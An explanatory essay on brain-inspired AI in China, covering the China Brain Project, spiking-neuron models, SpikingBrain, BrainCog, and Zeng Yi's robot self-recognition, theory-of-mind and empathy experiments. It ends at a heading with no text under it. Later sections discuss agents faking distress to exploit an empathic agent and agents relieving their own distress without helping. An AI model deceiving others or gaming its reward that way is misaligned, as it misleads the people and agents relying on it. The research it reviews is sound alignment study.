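# Brain-Inspired AI in China and the Claim That It Is a Safer Route to General AI

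## The China Brain Project and the researchers behind brain-inspired AI

Brain-inspired intelligence (类脑智能, *leinao zhineng*) is artificial intelligence whose design borrows from the structure, learning rules or functions of the brain. In China it is an established field with its own laboratories and state funding. Many of its best-known researchers work for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body that runs research institutes. Today's leading AI systems are built on language models, which are neural networks that predict text. Some of these researchers think brain-inspired intelligence is a better route than language models to general AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. One of them, Zeng Yi, also thinks it is a safer route.

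Those two beliefs need separate evidence. Engineers might copy the brain well enough to reach human ability and end up with a machine as capable of cruelty as people are, or they might build a kind machine that never becomes very clever. Most arguments in the Chinese literature concern ability.

Researchers also differ in how literally they take the word "inspired". *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, an article by Hannas and Chang in a US National Defense University journal, defines the field strictly, requiring its models to match the computation that living nerve tissue performs. Much of the work under the same label resembles that computation only loosely.

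### How a spiking neuron works

The field's characteristic building block is the spiking neuron. A unit in an ordinary neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a continuous number. A spiking neuron collects input over time and stays silent until the total reaches a threshold, when it sends one brief pulse and starts again. The usual simplified model is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give a version that, with the voltage returning to zero after each pulse, comes to this:

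v(t+1) = λ · (1 − s(t)) · v(t) + x(t+1)

s(t) = 1 if v(t) ≥ V, otherwise 0

Here v is the neuron's voltage, x the incoming signal, V the threshold and s the pulse, or spike. λ is the share of the voltage that carries over from one step to the next, and the rest leaks away.

Suppose the threshold is 1, half the voltage leaks away at each step, and a steady input of 0.6 arrives. The voltage goes to 0.6, then to 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, then to 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05. This exceeds the threshold, so the neuron fires, drops to zero and begins again, firing at every third step. If the input is 0.4 instead, the voltage climbs through 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 towards 0.8 but never exceeds 0.8, so the neuron never fires. Without the leak, it would have fired at the third step. The leak therefore makes the neuron sensitive to timing, because weak signals count only if they arrive close together.

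Spiking networks can save energy because, on a chip designed for them, a neuron that isn't firing does almost no work. But they are hard to train. Their all-or-nothing pulses, and voltages that depend on their own past, are poorly suited to the methods and hardware that engineers use to train large networks. This is one reason spiking networks stayed small while language models grew.

### Poo, Xu and Zeng

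Poo Mu-ming (also written Pu Muming) is a neuroscientist who built his career at American universities, including Berkeley, and became the first director of the Academy's Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai in 1999. Xu Bo's background is in language processing, and he heads the Academy's Institute of Automation (CASIA) in Beijing. The Academy brought neuroscientists and AI researchers together in 2015, when it expanded a year-old centre for brain science to include intelligence technology. Poo directed the centre and Xu was his deputy. Zeng led one of its teams, which worked on neural-network models at several scales.

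*Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Intelligence Technology*, an overview Poo and Xu wrote with Tan Tieniu, another CASIA researcher, shows what they wanted from the brain (Poo, Xu and Tan, 2016). The three complained that AI adapted poorly to new situations, needed a different system for each task and used too much power. Their example was AlphaGo, the Go program that had just beaten a world champion using 1,202 processor cores and 176 graphics chips. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Poo made much the same case at a Beijing seminar the next year. He said that the brain rewires itself over decades, while an AI system's learning structure stays fixed and needs enormous amounts of data (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2017).

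In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Xu and Poo returned to the subject and argued that language models grow by adding more neurons, layers and connections, without the brain's variety of cell types, selective wiring or modules. They proposed using biological learning rules to improve or replace backpropagation, the standard training method, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it. One such rule changes a connection according to the timing of spikes in the two neurons it joins. They also wanted models to learn by acting in an environment, and expected this embodiment to help language models develop towards general AI. Their programme aims to make AI more capable and cheaper to run.

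Zeng goes further than Poo and Xu, who say that the brain has useful lessons for AI. In October 2022, he told a Chinese science magazine that his team could reach AI that is "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans" only by mirroring the brain's structure and mechanisms, together with those of natural evolution. This was a month before ChatGPT appeared, so his position did not begin as a reaction to chatbots. His team pursues this approach mainly through BrainCog, a software platform for spiking networks.

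Zeng has long worked on both AI ethics and engineering. He joined the national expert committee on AI governance in 2019, founded a centre for AI ethics and governance at CASIA, and ran its brain-inspired cognitive intelligence laboratory. *People's Daily* still placed him at CASIA in January 2026. By July 2026, news coverage described him as a chair professor at Renmin University of China, also in Beijing, which suggests that he either moved in the first half of the year or took a second appointment.

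Not all of Zeng's colleagues share his concern with safety. Huang Tiejun, then head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and an advocate of brain emulation, told a conference in 2019 that humanity should certainly build superintelligence and had no reason to wait. In the same month, Zeng argued that AI confined to narrow tasks carries its own risks, because it will meet situations its designers did not foresee, and that some general ability might make a system more robust. Hannas and Chang, who quote both men, instead treat the research as a whole as a reason to pay more attention to AI safety.

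The belief that brain-inspired AI will lead to general AI is much more widely shared, at least inside the field. In a survey that Hannas and Chang cite, conducted before ChatGPT's release, 74 percent of Chinese AI scientists held this view, as did 83 percent of specialists in brain-inspired AI. The second figure is weak evidence because researchers tend to believe in their own subject. The specialists expected success to take over ten years, while the generalists were split between that and five to ten years.

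### One body, two wings

The Chinese state's interest in brain science predates the current enthusiasm for AI. China's science and technology plan for 2006–2020 listed brain science and cognition among eight frontier questions for basic research, and the detailed description included information-processing systems modelled on the brain. According to Poo and colleagues, by 2016 the main national research programmes had put about 1.4 billion yuan into brain science, and the National Natural Science Foundation had put in nearly 2 billion more.

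The China Brain Project was meant to coordinate this work. The science ministry convened more than ten expert meetings over two years, and the government approved the project in March 2016 for a 15-year term. The experts agreed on a design that became known as "one body, two wings". The body is basic research into how circuits of nerve cells produce perception, memory, decisions, empathy, language and self-awareness. One wing is the diagnosis and treatment of brain diseases, including autism, depression and dementia. The other is brain-inspired computing and brain-machine interfaces.

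In July 2016 the journal that published the overview reported that the project was about to start, but the Ministry of Science and Technology did not launch it until September 2021. The first phase had 59 projects, with about 3.15 billion yuan in state funding. The programme is one of a set of national science programmes that run to 2030, and it is now a little past its midpoint.

In their 2016 overview, Poo and colleagues put basic research at the centre of the project and described brain-inspired AI and disease as its two applications. They also said that brain science and brain-inspired research have completely different goals: to understand the brain and to produce new technology, respectively. Hannas and Chang write that the project "prioritized brain-inspired AI over other approaches". This wording has some authority because it comes from Poo's own October 2018 editorial, "Towards brain-inspired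 artificial intelligence". But readers of an article about China's AI strategy will probably take it to mean that AI came first in the project, which the 2016 overview does not support.

The most likely way to reconcile the two is to read "other approaches" as other approaches to AI. On that reading, the project prefers brain-like methods to alternatives such as larger conventional networks, but only within its computing wing. This preference is much narrower than the quotation suggests, and it would be a mistake to count the project's whole budget as funding for brain-like general AI.

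Hannas and Chang have stronger evidence in a different document, the State Council's 2017 AI development plan. Two of its eight headings for basic theory cover brain-inspired computing and hybrids of human and machine intelligence. In January 2018 the National Natural Science Foundation followed with nine funding categories for AI inspired by neuroscience and cognition. So brain-inspired AI does have official backing as AI policy, largely outside the China Brain Project.

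### The case against language models

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest collection of Chinese doubts about language models. It was written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University in Washington. Hannas, Chang and colleagues gathered public statements by leading Chinese scientists and then looked for matching research. They found 35 documents by searching for papers since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that mentioned both general AI and language models, and a web search added 43. The lead analyst removed 15 as off topic. A subject expert read the remaining 63 and chose 24 as examples of work on the problems that keep language models from becoming general.

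This method can show that such research exists, but not how common it is, because it includes no comparison with the much larger body of Chinese work that builds language models. Not all 24 papers are by sceptics. Judging by their titles, several aim to improve language models by tuning them more efficiently or adapting them to specialist subjects. Zeng's two papers are about spiking networks.

The ten scientists whom Hannas and colleagues quote make several different complaints:

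- **Scale.** Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, holds that adding parameters to existing models cannot produce general AI. He compares China's progress with them to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon.
- **Reasoning.** Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, says that the models reason weakly and do not know when they are wrong. He adds that new learning can wipe out old.
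- **Contact with the world.** Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University says that they do not truly understand physical reality, and Huang wants systems that take in information from several senses in real time.
- **Cost.** Zhang and Zheng both object to the computing power that the models consume.

Few of the ten want to abandon large models. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, one of China's main language-model companies, thinks that scaling still has a long way to go and that studying the brain might help. Official policy also includes both approaches. In the Beijing city government's May 2023 measures for general AI, four of the five items in the relevant section dealt with large models. The fifth covered "new paths", including brain-inspired intelligence and robots that learn by acting.

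Of the criticisms of language models, the one about reasoning has held up worst. Hannas and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the models had no explicit mechanism for reasoning, and that no theory supported the hope that it would emerge from predicting the next word. They cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, where they said the best AI systems solved around 30 percent of the puzzles and people solved 80 percent. OpenAI's o3 had passed 75 percent on that test the month before. By late 2026 language models had found computer-checked proofs of mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades, which makes it hard to maintain that they don't reason.

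Zhu's claim about scale is harder to judge, because developers did not just add parameters. They also gave models tools and used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to train them to work through problems at length. A sceptic could say Zhu was right that something extra was needed, but the additions were not spiking neurons or brain-like wiring. Hannas and colleagues do count reinforcement learning, and deep learning itself, as earlier successes of brain-inspired AI. But a definition that broad also covers today's language models, so brain-inspired AI would no longer be a separate route to general AI.

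The remaining objections hold up better. Language models still learn from vastly more text than any person reads, and they need far more power than a brain. It is also less clear how well they can handle the physical world than how well they can do mathematics. But none of this shows that they cannot become general, since an inefficient method may still succeed.

The safety argument in this critique comes mainly from Zhu. He wants a general AI to be driven by values, whereas today's models are driven by data, and he says people distrust large models partly because they cannot recognise their own values in them. Hannas and colleagues suspect that this view also appeals to a government worried about models it cannot censor, though Zhu does not say so. Like Zeng, Zhu wants good conduct to come from inside the machine, but he relies on a designed architecture of values and gives the biology of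 the brain no special role.

### SpikingBrain and Darwin Monkey

Two Chinese projects from 2025 show what the field can build at scale. Xu and his colleague Li Guoqi led the first, SpikingBrain-1.0, which came out of CASIA in September. It has two language models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 76 billion, of which 12 billion are active at a time. The team trained both on hundreds of graphics chips from MetaX, a Chinese manufacturer, partly to show that it could do so without Nvidia.

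SpikingBrain drew attention for the claim that it matched many open models with less than 2 percent of the usual training data. But Pan and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that Alibaba had already trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept its main weights, changed the architecture around them and trained the result on about 150 billion more tokens. The 2 percent figure compares this additional training with the roughly 10 trillion tokens that a model needs from scratch. It measures how much data it takes to convert an existing language model, and doesn't show whether a brain-like network can learn language from less text.

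The conversion also lost something. CASIA's successor model, which Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, described in April 2026, repeats the method with a newer parent and far less additional training. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, all three models score below their parents:

| Model | Parent | Added training (tokens) | MMLU score | Parent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
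| SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 150 billion | 65.8 | 74.2 |
| SpikingBrain-76B | Qwen2.5-7B | 160 billion | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| SpikingBrain2.0-5B | Qwen3-4B | 14 billion, then fine-tuning | 69.1 | 72.5 |

The gap is wider on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the reasoning version of SpikingBrain2.0 scored 33 percent, compared with 77 percent for the equivalent Qwen model. Further training with that Qwen model as the teacher raised its score to 47 percent.

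SpikingBrain gains speed on very long texts. A standard language model compares each word with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. SpikingBrain-7B instead keeps a running summary of the text and compares each word directly only with recent ones. With an input of a million tokens, it began to answer 26.5 times faster than Qwen2.5. The better-known figure, over 100 times faster at four million tokens, is partly an extrapolation, because the team could not run Qwen2.5 at that length and extended a fitted curve. For SpikingBrain2.0, which mixes its attention methods differently and was built from a different parent model, the speedup at four million tokens is about 10 times.

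None of this speed comes from spikes. Pan and colleagues liken the running summary to human memory, but developers of ordinary language models use the same techniques. Spiking is a separate step that uses a much simplified neuron. The team removes the neuron's leak, which made it sensitive to timing. They then divide each value inside the network by a threshold and round the result to get a number of spikes. A value of 2.6 with a threshold of 0.5 gives 5 spikes. The system can then write 5 in binary, as 101, and send two pulses over three time steps. This conversion is close to quantization, the common practice of rounding a network's numbers to reduce computation.

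The rounding lowers accuracy by only one to two percentage points on average and leaves about 69 percent of the possible spikes unsent. The team therefore estimates that each basic operation would use 97.7 percent less energy than standard 16-bit arithmetic, or 85.2 percent less than 8-bit arithmetic. Both estimates assume idealised chips that work only when a spike arrives. Ordinary graphics chips cannot achieve these savings. For SpikingBrain2.0, the researchers simulated the hardware and found a smaller power saving of 46 to 48 percent over an 8-bit design. That would still be valuable in a phone or a factory robot.

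Neither version has a safety aim. Pan and colleagues warn that cheaper models could spread harmful content more widely, and ask users to add their own guardrails and filters. The training mixture for SpikingBrain2.0 includes some safety examples, as those for ordinary language models do. The largest language models from Zeng's own institute to carry the brain-inspired label therefore rely on the outside controls that he considers inadequate.

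Darwin Monkey is a computer that Zhejiang University unveiled in August 2025. It links 960 of the university's Darwin 3 chips, which run spiking computation directly in hardware, for a total of more than 2 billion artificial neurons and over 100 billion connections. It draws about 2,000 watts, which is low for a supercomputer but a hundred times the power of a human brain, with around a fiftieth of the neurons. The developers have used it for early simulations of animal brains, from a worm's to a macaque's, and to run a model from the language-model company DeepSeek. They say it could serve as a base for future AI and help neuroscientists do fewer animal experiments, but they do not list making AI safer among its purposes.

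## BrainCog and the attempt to give machines a self

Zeng's team wants BrainCog, its open-source platform, to do more than produce cheaper or faster models. Its long-term goal, according to the project's website, *Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Engine*, is to build artificial brains for "conscious living machines" that will live alongside people. The team plans to give machines a self-model, an internal representation of their own body, actions, experience and identity. Zeng argues that a machine cannot understand anything without a self.

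### What BrainCog supplies

BrainCog is a set of components that *Brain-Cog* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. They include five models of the spiking neuron. The simplest only adds up its input, while the most detailed, the Hodgkin-Huxley model, simulates the channels that carry ions through the cell's membrane.

Users can also choose how to turn a number into spikes. With rate coding, a value of 0.75 makes the neuron fire with a probability of 0.75 at each time step, which gives about six spikes over eight steps. With temporal coding, the neuron fires only once, and earlier for larger values, so 0.75 gives a spike at step 8 − 6 = 2. Phase coding represents the value in a form close to binary. Population coding spreads it over several neurons, each most sensitive to a different range.

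BrainCog's most widely used biological learning rule is the one based on the timing of spikes, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity:

Δw = A₊ · e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ · e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

Here Δw is the change in the connection's strength, and Δt is the time from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's. A₊ and A₋ set the largest change, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes get further apart. With A₊ at 0.1 and τ₊ at 20 milliseconds, a receiving neuron that fires 10 milliseconds after the sender strengthens the connection by about 0.06. If it fires 40 milliseconds after, the gain is just over 0.01, and if it fires first, the connection weakens. Connections therefore come to record which events tend to follow which, without labelled training data.

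The platform also includes backpropagation, adapted to spikes, and a way to convert ordinary trained networks into spiking ones. The team's results suggest why it kept them. On MNIST, a standard and fairly easy test of recognizing handwritten digits, a spiking network trained by backpropagation reached 99.58 percent accuracy, compared with 97.9 percent for one that learned from spike timing without labels. The spike-timing network had a small advantage when data were scarce, scoring 51 percent after ten training examples, compared with 47 percent for an ordinary network of similar structure.

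The team has assembled these parts into models of brain regions such as the hippocampus and the motor cortex, and into circuits that correspond to 28 areas of the mammalian brain. Programs built on them have played Flappy Bird, steered drones and made an iCub humanoid robot play the piano. BrainCog also has whole-brain simulations of a mouse, a macaque and a human, but these reproduce the brain's structure from anatomical and imaging data. Its simulations of brain function, which model decision-making in a fruit fly and working memory in the prefrontal cortex, are more modest.

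The journal *Patterns* published the BrainCog paper in 2023, and newer projects cite it. *STEP* (2025) is a platform for comparing spiking versions of the transformer, the architecture behind language models. *BrainFuse* (2026) combines realistic biological modelling with standard AI methods. In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues presented a separate simulator in *CerebroSim* that handles 100 trillion connections on the LineShine supercomputer. They intend it for research on brain disorders and possible treatments, which is closer to the medical wing of the China Brain Project than to AI. Zeng's team revised its main theoretical paper on the self in June 2025.

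### The argument that understanding needs a self

In *Brain-inspired and Self-based Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Zeng, Zhao and colleagues start from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by its behaviour. They cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room against it. In this thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, so correct answers do not prove understanding. They then take from Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" the idea that awareness of one's own thoughts is crucial to self-consciousness. They say current AI processes information without understanding it because it has no sense of self. They conclude that a machine without a self cannot really think, and that giving machines a self is the way to general AI.

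Searle's argument is a poor reason to prefer brain-inspired programs, because it applies to them too. He considered a program that simulated a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron, and denied that it would understand Chinese. BrainCog runs as ordinary software on PyTorch, a standard deep learning toolkit. If the Chinese Room argument rules out understanding in language models, it also rules it out in a spiking network with a self-model.

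Descartes does not help much either, because he reached "I think, therefore I am" while doubting that he had a body, and Zeng and colleagues make the body the foundation of the self.

The argument also depends on what "understanding" means. If it means the ability to apply knowledge to new problems, language models that prove open conjectures have a good deal of it, with or without a self. If it means subjective awareness, a robot's success at a task doesn't prove the robot has it, and nobody knows how to test for it directly.

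The premise that current AI has no self can itself be tested. *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots* (2025) tests whether a language model that also handles images and other sensor data can learn to recognise itself from its own movements when it controls a mobile robot. The paper treats self-awareness in AI as an unresolved question, which seems right.

### Five levels of self

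Zeng and colleagues divide the self into levels, numbered from zero, and expect each to support the next:

| Level | What the system should be able to do | What the team has tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Perception and learning | Sense its surroundings and recognise what is there | A robot identified 40 objects by sight, sound and touch with 94 percent accuracy |
| 1. Bodily self | Model its own body and predict its movements | Mirror test, rubber hand illusion |
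| 2. Autonomous self | Explore, remember and learn what its own actions cause | Conditioned reflexes, video games, drone flight |
| 3. Social self | Tell itself from others and infer what they think and feel | False-belief test, cooperation, altruistic rescue |
| 4. Conceptual self | Hold a life story, an identity, values and goals | No experiment in the 2024 version |

The scheme adapts earlier ones, including the psychologist Ulric Neisser's 1988 list of five kinds of self-knowledge. Neisser's list included a "private self", which has a stream of consciousness and knows its own inner life. None of Zeng's levels corresponds to it, although Zeng and colleagues open the paper by arguing that current AI lacks exactly this. They expect awareness to come from feedback instead, with the higher levels supervising the lower ones until information processing turns into understanding. They describe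 this feedback at length but report no experiment that adds a self to a learning system and measures how much its understanding improves.

Some of the tests in the table are also weak evidence of a self. Even sea slugs can be conditioned, for example. The team's conditioning model is still good engineering. It reproduces 15 known effects from animal experiments, and a robot that used it to navigate at low speed could cope with up to 3.5 times that speed in simulation without retraining.

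The lack of a result for the conceptual self, the framework's top level, matters most for safety because that is where a machine would hold its values and goals. Zeng and colleagues revised the paper in 2025 but left the abstract unchanged. It includes the conceptual self in the framework but reports no result for it. BrainCog's publication list still showed the paper as a preprint in May 2026.

### Three robots and a mirror

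In the classic mirror test, an experimenter secretly marks an animal's face and puts the animal in front of a mirror. If the animal uses the reflection to find the mark on its own face, it has apparently recognized itself. Researchers widely accept the test as a measure of self-awareness in animals, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

In *Toward Robot Self-Consciousness (II)*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2018), including Xu Bo, gave the test to three robots that looked exactly alike, so that none could pick itself out by appearance. Each robot first learned what its own movements looked like by moving its arm at random while spike-timing plasticity linked the neurons for each commanded angle to those for the angle it saw. In one illustration, a robot kept moving to 88° while the other two moved at random 100 times. Only the sight of 88° regularly accompanied the robot's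 own command, so that link became the strongest. From then on, the robot expected to see 88° whenever it made that movement.

All three robots then moved at once in front of the mirror. Each compared the angles it expected with those it saw in each reflection, and counted a match if they differed by no more than 4°, roughly the normal error in its measurements. If the angles were spread evenly over a full circle, another robot would match by chance only about once in 45 movements, so a short sequence is enough for a robot to identify its own reflection. The researchers then shone a laser on the head of one robot, which touched the corresponding place. The robots recognised themselves in all nine tests.

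So a robot can learn how its commands relate to what it sees, and use this to find itself among identical machines, without being aware of anything. According to its documentation, the simulated version, BrainCog's *Mirror Test*, has no measurement error, so the team sets the permitted difference to zero. Each robot only has to find the reflection whose angles equal its own predictions, which a short conventional program could also do.

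Zeng and colleagues anticipate this objection. They write that telling self from others is "not a simple classification problem" because the robot draws on an understanding of itself. They are partly right. The robot uses its own motor commands, which an outside observer sorting the same images would not have, and in that sense its information is first-person. But the robot is still comparing a private signal with a public one, and calling the result understanding assumes what the experiment was supposed to show.

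Raúl Arrabales Moreno, who writes about machine consciousness, came to a similar conclusion about earlier robots built by Junichi Takeno, which could tell their reflection from a physically identical robot with 70 percent accuracy. He was reluctant to call them self-conscious and granted only that information about the recognised image was available for them to use. He was writing in a blog post about different machines, but his objection also applies here, because a better score does not change the kind of ability involved.

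Zeng could fairly ask why the same behaviour should count as self-awareness in a chimpanzee but not in a robot. The best answer is that nobody designed the chimpanzee to pass the mirror test, so its success suggests broader mental abilities, whereas an engineer can give a robot just the abilities the test requires. *Robot in the mirror* breaks the test down into such abilities. To rule out the possibility that the robots have only these, Zeng's team would need to show them using their self-model for something they had not been built or trained to do.

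### The rubber hand illusion

In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter hides a person's real hand, places a rubber one in view and strokes both at the same time, and the person may begin to feel that the rubber hand is their own. Zhao, Lu and Zeng (2023), in *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion*, adapted a macaque version of the experiment for an iCub robot, without the stroking. The macaque research came from Poo's former base, the Institute of Neuroscience, whose paper *Representation of Bodily Self-Consciousness in the Macaque Brain* describes parallel tests on people and recordings from the monkeys' brains. This is one case where Chinese brain science contributed directly to brain-inspired AI, as the China Brain Project's planners had hoped.

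The iCub first moved at random while watching its hand, and learned to match what it saw with its body sense, the internal signals about where its limbs are. The researchers then hid the hand behind a tablet, which filmed it with a rear camera and showed the robot the image rotated by up to 45°. They had the robot point at a target, and used its error to measure how far its estimate of its hand's position had shifted towards the rotated image.

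With the picture rotated by 12°, the estimate drifted by the full 12°, so the robot relied entirely on vision. At 30° it drifted by 24°. At 45° it didn't drift at all, so the robot relied entirely on its body sense. Zhao and colleagues say that the robot already relied mainly on body sense at medium offsets, but their own figure does not fit that description well, because the estimate at 30° was 24° from the real hand and only 6° from the picture.

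This pattern arises because each of the model's neurons responds to a range of angles. When the seen and felt positions are close together, they excite many of the same neurons and the network merges them, but it keeps them separate when they are too far apart to overlap much. When the researchers widened these ranges in simulation to make the body sense less precise, the illusion persisted at larger offsets, which agrees with recent research on people.

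This is the best supported of the three experiments as a model of how brains combine sight and body sense, because its results resemble data from living animals. It is much weaker evidence that the robot has a sense of owning its body. People experiencing the rubber hand illusion can say that the hand feels like theirs, whereas the robot only makes pointing errors. Statistical models that calculate whether two signals probably share a cause can also reproduce the illusion, and nobody takes that as evidence that the models feel anything.

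### What another robot wrongly believes

The social self requires theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend. Psychologists often test for it with a false-belief task. A child watches someone hide an object and leave, then sees another person move it. Most children know at age four, but not at three, that the first person will look in the old place.

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind*, based their robot version on an experiment with 18-month-old infants. They first gave two groups of robots different experience with a blindfold. One group learned that it blocked their view. The other had a blindfold that looked the same but was transparent. All the robots also learned that an object still exists when a box covers it. The test then had four steps:

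1. A blue robot and a red robot watch as someone hides a toy ladybird in a yellow box.
2. The experimenter holds a blindfold in front of the blue robot and moves the ladybird to a green box.
3. The experimenter removes the blindfold.
4. The red robot has to point to where the ladybird is "according to the blue robot", and then to where it thinks the ladybird is.

A red robot that had learned blindfolds were opaque pointed to the yellow box for the blue robot and to the green box for itself. One that had used the transparent blindfold pointed to the green box both times. The robots succeeded in all 20 repetitions, and in another 20 where the blue robot turned its back instead. Both groups saw the same scene in the test, so only their past experience could account for the different answers. The robots were therefore using what they had learned about themselves to make inferences about another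 robot.

The robot learned what a blindfold does, but the researchers supplied much of the rest, including the idea that others have beliefs of their own. Only two small networks in the model learned, the larger with 24 input neurons, three hidden neurons and two outputs. All the other connections stayed fixed. The fixed part included separate stores for the robot's own belief and the other robot's, and the question determined which one the robot used. Conventional image recognition identified each robot. When the team cut the connections that suppress the robot's own view, the robot attributed its own knowledge to the blue robot and failed the test, much as a young child does.

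The task does not require a self either. *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind* (2024) describes an earlier program that passed using rules its designers had written for that task. ToMnet, a neural network that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2018, is a more serious challenge. It passed a false-belief test after learning from the behaviour of other agents, and as Zeng and colleagues themselves note, it did not need to be able to perform that behaviour itself. Drawing on one's own experience is evidently only one way to learn about other minds.

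Zeng's team has since applied theory of mind to safety. *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks* (2022) describes an agent that works out which dangers another agent cannot see and helps it avoid them. But knowing what someone wrongly believes is as useful for deceiving them as for helping them, so a machine with theory of mind would still need a reason to help.

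## The experiments on empathy and altruism

Zeng's team looks for that reason in affective empathy, which means responding to another's emotional state with a matching one. If another's pain sets off something like pain in a machine, the machine can end its own distress by helping. Two of the team's main studies, from 2022 and 2024, build on this idea. A third, from 2025, instead has an agent value another's situation as if the agent were in it. Most of the agents are small programs that move around a grid.

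### Agents that share pain

*Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) uses a task based on an experiment in which rats learned to free a trapped companion. The researchers first gave one agent an equivalent of pain. The agent predicts where each move will take it. When it hits a dangerous object, its controls go wrong, so a command to go right moves it left. The program treats the resulting prediction error as pain and turns the agent from green to red.

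The agent also sees its own colour 200 milliseconds after the neurons that produce the change start firing, and spike-timing plasticity links the two events. After 100 rounds of training, seeing red is enough to activate the agent's pain neurons, even when another agent is the one showing it. The neurons in between act like mirror neurons, which in animals fire both when the animal does something and when it sees another do the same. Another group fires only when the agent itself is showing pain, which lets the network distinguish its own pain from another agent's.

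In the rescue experiment, the researchers put a second agent in a danger zone it could not leave, and the first in a safe zone with a switch. The second agent hit a dangerous object and turned red, which put the first into its pain state too. Sooner or later the first agent touched the switch by accident, which opened the wall. The second agent then recovered and the shared pain stopped. The relief served as a reward in the first agent's learning rule, so the agent learned the quickest way to the switch. But it had nothing else to do, so helping did not require it to give anything up. Feng and colleagues call their pain model a prototype.

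Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, added a conflict of interest. Their agent earns 10 points for reaching its own goal and loses 1 for every step, so a detour to help has a price. Shared distress suppresses a group of simulated dopamine neurons. When the distress ends they fire faster, and the agent earns an extra reward:

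extra reward = 30 × (actual firing rate − expected firing rate)

The researchers also varied the agent's empathy by inhibiting some of its emotion neurons. With those neurons firing at 95 percent, the trained agent helped in every episode. At 70 percent it helped in five to nine episodes out of ten, at 45 percent in three to six, and at 20 percent or below in none. It began to help when the extra reward exceeded 47.3 percent of the total. If the task reward is 10, that is about 9 points, or a difference of 0.3 in the firing rates multiplied by 30. If the researchers had multiplied by 10 instead, the same difference would have been worth 3 points, and the agent would have carried on with its own task.

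Zhao and colleagues openly say that they deliberately gave altruism extra weight, following the principle of "never remaining indifferent to others in distress". They also point out that people who score higher on an empathy questionnaire give more weight to others' interests, as their agents do. But they built the model so that more emotional firing brings more reward for helping, so it could hardly have produced the opposite result.

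A group experiment is harder to interpret. Three agents share a field with ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gives every agent 6 points and takes 4 from the agent that clears it. Fully empathic agents cleared 8.5 drifts on average, and agents without empathy cleared 0.3. But the agent that clears a drift still gains 2 points overall, so even a selfish agent should clear some if nobody else will. A deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning method, cleared 4.3 drifts without any empathy. The spiking agents without empathy are therefore a poor model of ordinary self-interest, and comparing 0.3 with 8.5 exaggerates what empathy adds. Agents trained on shared rewards, which cleared 6.7 drifts, are a fairer comparison.

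The November 2025 revision of the paper includes a test directly relevant to safety. The researchers paired a highly empathic agent with one that faked distress half the time. Over ten trials, the empathic agent made 124 genuine rescues and 63 useless ones, and reached its own goal only four times. The researchers then had it check whether the other agent's surroundings were really dangerous. The useless rescues stopped, and it reached its goal in all ten trials. Zhao and colleagues concede that the deception was crude and that a cleverer one would be harder to counter.

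Other groups have also worked on protecting agents from exploitation. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), Kong, Huang and colleagues, including Zhu Songchun, built agents that cooperate by giving each other rewards but hold back from agents that would exploit them. An assistant that anyone can steer by acting upset would not be safe, so this kind of empathy also needs some judgement.

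Another weakness is that the agent is rewarded for ending its own distress. In the team's 2022 and 2024 grid experiments, the only way to do that is to help. An agent that could look away, or paint its companion green, would get the same relief without helping. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, a master's thesis otherwise sympathetic to machine empathy, Wyrick (2025) warns that another's pain can overwhelm people and lead them to reduce their own discomfort instead of helping.

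### The vat experiment

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes its scenario from a well-known Chinese story in which the future historian Sima Guang, then a boy, smashes a large vat of water to save a child who has fallen in. Tong, Lu and colleagues chose the story because two kinds of good behaviour conflict in it. A considerate agent should normally avoid breaking things, but here it should break the vat to save the child.

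Their grid has only 35 squares, seven by five. The agent can move in four directions, wait, or smash every vat next to it at once. It earns 1.00 for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 at each step. The task has no reward for rescuing anyone and no penalty for breaking vats. An agent that steps into a vat stays trapped until the episode ends, so it experiences the situation it will later have to recognise in someone else.

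The researchers built six layouts. Two contain only empty vats, and in both the agent must choose between a shortcut through a vat and a longer way round. The other four have a person in a vat. In some, the vat is on or near the agent's route, and in others the agent has to make a detour to reach it. In SmashAndDetourEnv, smashing from the nearest side would also break an empty vat.

### Learning from random rewards

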